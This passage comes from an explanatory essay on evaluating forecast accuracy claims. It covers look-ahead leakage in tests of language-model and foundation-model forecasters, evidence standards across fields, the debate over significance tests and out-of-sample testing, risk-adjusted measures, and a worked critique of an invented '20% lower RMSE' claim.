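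- Adding the four quarters of 2024 left the results largely unchanged. But four quarters can't change an average over more than 50 by much, and by the models' stated cutoffs only the last one or two were truly unseen.

They also gave the econometric models the same kind of advantage by estimating them on the whole period. In ordinary times, this widened the lead of one of the central bank's models over the language models. With the pandemic included, the language models still did better, but their lead over two of the three econometric models shrank. This makes the comparison fairer but can't show how accurate either kind of model would be on new data.

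*BISTRO* (2026) describes a time-series foundation model built by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS economists took MOIRAI, a general model trained on 27 billion data points, and trained it further on the BIS's macroeconomic data. Forecasting from June 2021, a simple autoregression predicted that US inflation would soon fall back, while the BISTRO model predicted a more persistent rise. The paper uses this success as its main illustration, but acknowledges in a footnote that the training data included this period. It argues that a model that had memorised the series would have reproduced the surge perfectly. The imperfect forecast does rule out exact recall, but the model may still have partly recalled the series.

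The better evidence comes from four periods that the economists kept out of BISTRO's training sample: 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023–24. In those periods, BISTRO usually had a lower RMSE than the autoregression, especially at longer horizons. Results were mixed for advanced economies outside the United States and the euro area, partly because of large errors for Britain and New Zealand in 2023–24.

Withholding these years prevents BISTRO from memorising them during its additional training, but it doesn't put the model in the position of a forecaster at the time. The version tested on 1995 had also trained on most of the following three decades, so it could have learned how inflation behaves from later events. MOIRAI's original training data also included economic series, which may overlap with the withheld years. Only the 2023–24 test comes close to a test on the future, and it covers a single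 episode of falling inflation.

### What the remedies cost

The fake-date results suggest that telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work reliably. Researchers can instead mask names and dates, but this also removes useful context and may not hide the period, since a collapse in output like that of 2020 is recognisable without a date. Masking can also change accuracy for other reasons. Arunkumar and colleagues cite work by Glasserman and Lin in which removing company names from headlines improved simulated trading results even within the training period, which suggests that the names had been distracting the model.

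Training models only on text up to a given date is more convincing, but it limits their size because each date needs its own training run. DatedGPT consists of twelve models with yearly cutoffs, each with about 1.3 billion parameters and trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Eliseev and Seleznev note that dated models are several orders of magnitude smaller than leading ones, so we can learn little from testing them about how a large dated model would have forecast. Yearly cutoffs also discard legitimate information, since a forecast made in December has to come from a model whose training stopped the previous December.

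Keeping later data out of a numerical model takes much less computing. Carriero and colleagues first trained MACROCAST on about ten million artificial series, which took roughly 28 hours on one graphics processor. For each forecast date, they then spent nine minutes training it further on simulations from models fitted to the data available at the time. MACROCAST has only one million parameters, yet it beat a simple autoregression in about 80% of combinations of series and horizon. It also beat Chronos-2, a leading foundation model with 120 million parameters, in most comparisons, even though Chronos-2 may have been trained on later data. But this is still a simulated test, and the researchers chose what kinds of artificial series to include, such as ones with sudden breaks, after seeing how the economy had behaved.

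Testing many series over a short period avoids retraining. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) does this for the labour market, scoring language models mainly on dates at or after their late-2023 cutoffs, and acknowledges that this leaves little data. All the series share the same few months of economic news, which limits the evidence they add, as discussed earlier in relation to pooling.

Forecasts archived live, before the outcome is published, give the strongest protection against leakage. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four language models with web search nowcast sixteen US indicators every hour until each official release. When they let the models continue after a release, the nowcasts jumped to the published figure. A model that can search the web therefore needs a live test, because it can look up a published figure even if its training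 data end before the release.

The releases ran from December 2025 to May 2026. The best model, GPT-5, tied with the median forecast of professional economists, scoring +0.004, where zero means equal to the professionals. The score measures how well the nowcasts would have explained share-price movements after each release, and +0.004 corresponds to a 0.4% lower RMSE in predicting those movements.

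The archive contains hundreds of thousands of nowcasts but only about 80 outcomes. In one part of the study, GPT-5 placed 1,423 simulated bets on a single GDP figure. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a live test covers few releases, and they are continuing to collect forecasts.

Waiting for more unseen data solves this only if the forecasting method stays the same. Detecting a 10% RMSE reduction can take decades of quarterly forecasts, and no language model will stay in use that long. A long archive of live forecasts is therefore useful for evaluating an institution, or a rule such as always using the newest model, but not one particular model. Even institutional archives have gaps. For example, the New York Fed's live nowcasts stopped in September 2021 and resumed in September 2023, so there are none for most of the inflation surge and the start of its reversal.

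## Standards of evidence in different fields

In two years, a forecaster of hourly electricity prices can compare 17,520 forecasts with their outcomes, while a forecaster of quarterly GDP can compare only eight. A two-year record can therefore be ample evidence in one field and very little in another. Fields also have different standards for benchmarks, reporting of uncertainty and disclosure by researchers.

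| Field | Usual test | Usual benchmark | Uncertainty | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and finance | Often 15–30 years, one or a few series | Autoregression, no change or historical mean | Tests of equal accuracy | Depends on the journal |
| Weather | Daily forecasts over seasons or years; for seasonal forecasts, past decades | Climatology or persistence | Significance estimates beside the score | Number of forecasts and the errors behind the score |
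| Electricity prices | At least a year of daily forecasts | Two open-source models | Tests of equal accuracy | Data, code and exact test dates |
| M competitions | Up to 18 months of each series, thousands of series | Seasonally adjusted no change | Originally none | Data and nearly all methods |
| Machine learning | The last part of each shared data set | Earlier neural networks, sometimes no change | Optional, though some new benchmarks give intervals | Usually code |

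### What the guidelines ask for

The broadest guidelines are the 32 principles that Armstrong (2001) set out in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*. They include fixing the criteria in advance, comparing a method with reasonable alternatives and obtaining a large sample of independent forecast errors. Researchers often ignore such advice. Armstrong examined 105 empirical papers from two forecasting journals and found that only 58% compared reasonable alternatives. In one extreme case, the researchers fitted their own model to 28 observations and its rival to just two older ones.

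A short test can lead a company to choose a less accurate forecasting method. Focus Forecasting, a procedure popular with businesses, compares several simple rules on just three monthly forecasts. Armstrong cites a study in which its median percentage error was 18% higher than a standard smoothing method's on monthly series and 32% higher on quarterly series.

*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (Lago et al., 2021) proposed rules for testing price forecasts. Many earlier studies had tested models on four weeks, one from each season, which could easily miss price spikes. The paper asks for a test period of at least a year, and its open data sets reserve two years for testing. It also provides code for two strong benchmarks, a regression and a neural network, so that researchers don't have to build their own and risk tuning them badly.

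The M competitions, which are large public forecasting contests, test methods on many time series rather than over many years. The first had 1,001 series, the third 3,003 and the fourth 100,000. Critics of the first competition objected that the outcomes were already known, so the organisers ran the second in real time and got similar results. Armstrong takes this as support for testing forecasts on withheld past data, at least for methods that only extrapolate a series.

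The choice of error measure matters more when there are many series. Armstrong advises against using RMSE to compare methods across series. He and Collopy ranked 11 methods on different samples of about 20 series from the first competition. The rankings from different samples had an average correlation of only 0.2 when based on RMSE, compared with 0.7 when based on how often each method beat a no-change forecast. In another analysis of the same competition, one method had the lowest RMSE because of large errors in just five of the 1,001 series. This objection is weaker for an RMSE reduction on a single series, where there are no differences in scale.

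In machine learning, Hewamalage and colleagues recommend testing from several forecast origins and checking for look-ahead, known there as leakage. They demonstrate leakage on a random walk, where no method can truly beat a no-change forecast. Their method separates the series into slow and fast movements and forecasts each part. Its RMSE was 10% below that of the no-change forecast when they separated the whole series before setting aside the test data, but 63% above when they used only the data available at each origin. A rule against fitting the model to the test period would not prevent this error unless it also covered data preparation.

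Hewamalage and colleagues list significance tests as an optional last step. Some recent benchmarks attach a margin of error to the score instead. *fev-bench*, by Shchur and co-authors (2025), covers 100 forecasting tasks and gives confidence intervals for its skill scores, calculated by repeatedly resampling the tasks. These intervals show how much the score depends on which tasks are included, but not how it would change in different years, so they can be too narrow if many tasks share the same test period.

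### Do significance tests help?

In 2001, Armstrong still saw a use for significance tests when comparing reasonable methods on small samples. By 2007 he had concluded that researchers should never use them to report findings. "About two years ago, I was a reasonable person", he wrote in a comment on Decision Science News' *Should you test for statistical significance?*

Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, argues that readers and even journal reviewers misinterpret significance tests, that journals favour significant results, and that the tests distract from the size of a gain. He recommends that researchers instead report effect sizes and confidence intervals, repeat studies and combine their results.

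Armstrong's main example is the third M competition. Its organisers concluded that averaging three methods reduced errors, because the combined forecast's error was 4.7% lower than the typical method's. Koning, Franses, Hibon and Stekler applied significance tests and wrote that the superiority of the combination "has not been proven". Armstrong objects that they compared the combination with the best of the three methods, which a forecaster could not have identified in advance. He also cites 30 earlier comparisons. The combined forecast beat the typical component in all of them, reducing error by 12.5% on average. Some of these comparisons used as few as six forecasts, and he argues that a significance test would only have led people to discard them.

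Armstrong is right that the two comparisons answer different questions. But combining forecasts is a poor example for deciding whether tests are useful, because much of the result is arithmetic. The absolute error of a simple average can never exceed the average absolute error of its components, and the same is true of squared errors. In the earlier example, no such rule guarantees that the model will beat the benchmark, so chance is a serious alternative explanation.

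Three commentators responded to Armstrong in the same journal. According to his reply, *Statistical Significance Tests are Unnecessary Even When Properly Done and Properly Interpreted* (2007), all three agreed that researchers often misuse significance tests and that readers misinterpret them. Two rejected his claim that even proper tests are unnecessary. Mayer (2012) responds to similar criticism of economists. He argues that whether an effect exists is a legitimate scientific question, and that economists confuse statistical significance with practical importance less often than critics say. He agrees that economists should present confidence intervals more often.

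If a 95% confidence interval for the forecast improvement excludes zero, the corresponding two-sided test at the 5% level also rejects zero improvement. The interval also shows how large the gain might be. Searching over models or ignoring serial correlation makes both methods less reliable.

Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, objects that a forecaster has to choose a model, and a test that finds no significant difference leaves the choice open. Kunst simulated series from a range of simple processes and compared two models on ten forecasts at a time. Averaged over all the processes, the Diebold-Mariano test found no significant difference between the models in about 90% of cases. Kunst also doubts that two different models are ever exactly equal in accuracy, as the null hypothesis assumes.

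This objection is strong when switching models costs nothing. In the earlier case of a true 10% RMSE reduction and an error correlation of 0.9, an eight-quarter test has about a 13% chance of a significant result, but the better model has the lower RMSE about 75% of the time. Picking the model with the lower RMSE is therefore usually correct, and waiting for significance usually means keeping the worse forecast. Waiting makes more sense if the new model is expensive to run or was picked as the best of many candidates. A test result that justifies choosing one model over another can still be weak evidence for a published claim that it is 20% better.

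### Does holding data back give stronger evidence?

Testing a model on data withheld from estimation guards against overfitting, but it leaves less data for the test. Inoue and Kilian argued in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (2005) that this loss of data explains why many predictors are significant in the full sample but not in a withheld part of it. They concluded that the full-sample result will typically be more credible, although economists had often taken the lack of significance in the withheld data as proof that the full-sample result was spurious.

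Suppose 160 quarters of data are available and a predictor truly reduces RMSE by 2.7%. A one-sided test at the 5% level on the full sample would detect this predictor 91% of the time. A test on the last 40 quarters would detect it only 44% of the time, even if the forecaster knew the true coefficients, and a test on the last eight quarters would detect it only 17% of the time.

Diebold took a similar position in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015). For comparing models, he recommends full-sample methods such as information criteria, which reward a close fit but penalize each extra coefficient. He still considers simulated tests useful for showing how models performed during particular episodes.

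Defenders of testing on withheld data point out that a model can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. Armstrong's 2001 guidelines cite interest-rate models that explained up to 99.6% of past variation but forecast the next month worse than a no-change forecast. They also cite the economist Milton Friedman's account of his regression on metal alloys, which fitted the data closely and predicted that two new alloys would survive several hundred hours at high temperature, but both broke in less than four hours.

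These examples show the risk of judging a model by its fit alone, which Inoue, Kilian and Diebold don't recommend. Friedman's case also shows that testing on withheld data may not be enough. The new alloys differed from those he had studied, so his model might have passed a test on withheld results for the old alloys and still failed on the new ones.

The defenders' better argument is that holding back later data can protect against false successes from searching through many predictors. As with the twenty models earlier, a researcher who tries twenty useless and unrelated predictors on the full sample has a 64% chance of at least one false success. Choosing the best predictor on early data and testing only that one on later data reduces the chance to 5%. Clark's *Can Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons Help Prevent Overfitting?* (2004) uses simulations to show that such a procedure can provide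 this protection. The chance returns to 64% if the researcher tests all twenty predictors on the later data.

A full-sample test can also correct for the researcher's search through many predictors. With a Bonferroni correction for twenty predictors, it would detect the useful predictor in the example 58% of the time, still more often than a single test on the last 40 quarters. But the correction requires knowing how many predictors the researcher tried, and readers often don't know. Testing on data that did not exist when the researcher chose the model protects against the effects of the search without requiring that number.

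The best way to compare models also depends on the purpose of the comparison. In Kunst's simulations, information criteria were better at identifying the process that generated the data, but comparing forecasts could be better at finding the most accurate forecasting model. These can be different models, because a true model with many coefficients may forecast worse than a simpler one. Random forests and neural networks often have no clear count of coefficients for an information criterion to penalise, so it is hard to avoid testing them on withheld data.

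Cross-validation uses every observation for both estimation and testing. The researcher divides the data into parts, withholds one, estimates the model on the rest and tests it on the withheld part, then repeats this for each part. Some training data therefore come from after the test dates. Hewamalage and colleagues still recommend the method for short series if the model uses only past values, the series is stable and the errors have no remaining serial correlation. Cross-validation would give false reassurance if the economy changed after the sample ended.

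### Judging the risk as well as the average gain

Two models with the same average gain can differ in how badly they fail. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, proposes treating the switch from the benchmark to the model as an investment and the loss differential as its return. He then applies measures that investors use to compare funds.

The table applies four of them to the earlier eight-quarter example. The last column adds the crisis quarter, in which the benchmark missed by 10 percentage points and the model by 8.

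| Measure | Definition | Eight quarters | With the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | Average differential ÷ its standard deviation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Sortino ratio | Average differential ÷ root mean square of the losses, counting wins as zero | 0.97 | 207 |
| Omega ratio | Total gains ÷ total losses | 3.0 | 453 |
| Maximum drawdown | Largest fall in the running total from an earlier peak | 0.05 | 0.05 |

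The Sharpe ratio adds little to a significance test, since multiplying it by the square root of the number of forecasts gives the Diebold-Mariano statistic when there is no serial correlation. The Sortino and Omega ratios don't penalise a model for large wins, which makes sense when describing the past, because nobody minds an unexpectedly good forecast. But a single large win can raise both ratios enormously, even though it is little evidence of how often the model will fail in future.

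A fifth measure, the Edge ratio, compares a model with its best rival in each period. It divides the model's total winning margin by its total losing margin, then multiplies by the number of rivals. The ratio is about 1 if all the models are equally informative, and zero if the model always comes second. Adding or removing a rival can change the ratio.

Goulet Coulombe applied these measures to US forecasts one, two and four quarters ahead, with an autoregression as the benchmark. The main test ran from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019. For GDP one quarter ahead, neural networks reduced MSE by more than the Survey of Professional Forecasters did, but the survey had a Sortino ratio of 1.80 against the networks' 1.09, and its forecasts were seldom much worse than the benchmark's. At longer horizons, the survey had the best Sortino ratios by a wide margin.

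He concludes that models can often beat the professionals on average accuracy, but that beating them is much harder after adjusting for risk. The GDP results support this best, although kernel ridge regression beat the professionals on both measures at one quarter ahead, with a Sortino ratio of 2.85. For unemployment, the professionals struggled to beat the autoregression at short horizons.

The extra measures can separate models with similar average errors. In forecasts of unemployment four quarters ahead, a random forest reduced MSE by 20% and a neural network by 18% (about 11% and 9% in RMSE), but their Sortino ratios were 4.8 and 0.5. TabPFN, a foundation model trained only on artificial data, did best, with a 48% reduction in MSE and a Sortino ratio of 6.1.

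For inflation before the pandemic, Goulet Coulombe's own neural network matched the professional forecasters on average and had a higher Sortino ratio, 2.0 against 1.2. After 2021, it was the only model to beat the autoregression, but he presents the results for that period as suggestive because it covers only about 13 to 17 quarters. The professionals had only the data published at the time, so any later revisions in the models' data would favour the models.

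A method's gain can vary widely from one series to another. In the 48,000 monthly series of the fourth M competition, the winning method reduced scaled absolute error by an average of 11.6% against the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast, with a standard deviation across series of 71 percentage points. The average is precise because there are so many series, but a company with one series can infer very little from it about the gain to expect.

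### A claim of "20% lower RMSE over two years"

Despite their disputes, the guidelines share much of their advice, which the table applies to an invented claim. A research team announces that its new model forecasts quarterly GDP growth with "20% lower RMSE over two years". In a short note, the team explains that it simulated eight one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 2024 and 2025, using today's revised data and re-estimating the model each quarter. The RMSE was 0.50 percentage points for an autoregression and 0.40 for the model, which was the best of six versions. The team has not published its data or code.

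| Advice | Does the claim follow it? |
|---|---|
| Test on outcomes not used in estimation | Yes |
| Score both forecasts on the same dates | Yes |
| Give the errors in their original units | Yes |
| Compare with simple and strong alternatives | Partly: an autoregression, but neither no change nor the forecast now in use |
| Fix choices in advance, or allow for the search | Partly: the note mentions six versions but makes no allowance for them |
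| Use only information available at the time | No: the data include later revisions |
| Obtain many independent forecasts in varied conditions | No: eight forecasts, and no recession |
| Report uncertainty | No |
| Let others reproduce the result | No |

If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.9, an approximate 95% range for the true change in RMSE runs from a 41% reduction to an 8% increase. Under Ashley's assumptions, the gain would have to reach about 27% to be significant. Choosing the best of six versions weakens the evidence further. If all six were as accurate as the autoregression, and every pair of methods had an error correlation of 0.9, the best version would still show an average reduction of about 13%.

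The same claim would be much stronger evidence of improvement for electricity prices. Two years contain 730 daily forecasts, and if these were independent, the range would run from a 17% to a 22% reduction. Serial correlation and price spikes would widen the range, and the test would still cover only two winters, but chance would no longer plausibly explain the whole gain.

The GDP team could replace its headline with a fuller statement: "In eight simulated forecasts for 2024 and 2025, our model had an RMSE of 0.40 points, compared with 0.50 for an autoregression. We chose it from six versions after seeing the results. The data are compatible with anything from a 41% reduction in RMSE to an 8% increase, and this range does not account for our choice of version." The team should also report the RMSEs of a no-change forecast and of the forecast it currently uses, the mean absolute errors, and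 the results for the other five versions.

The team could get stronger evidence by repeating the test on archived data for the past 20 years and reporting recessions separately. If the reduction were still 20% over those 80 forecasts, the range would narrow to between 12% and 27%, though the team would still have to allow for having chosen among six versions. The team could also publish the code, stop changing the model and start a live test.
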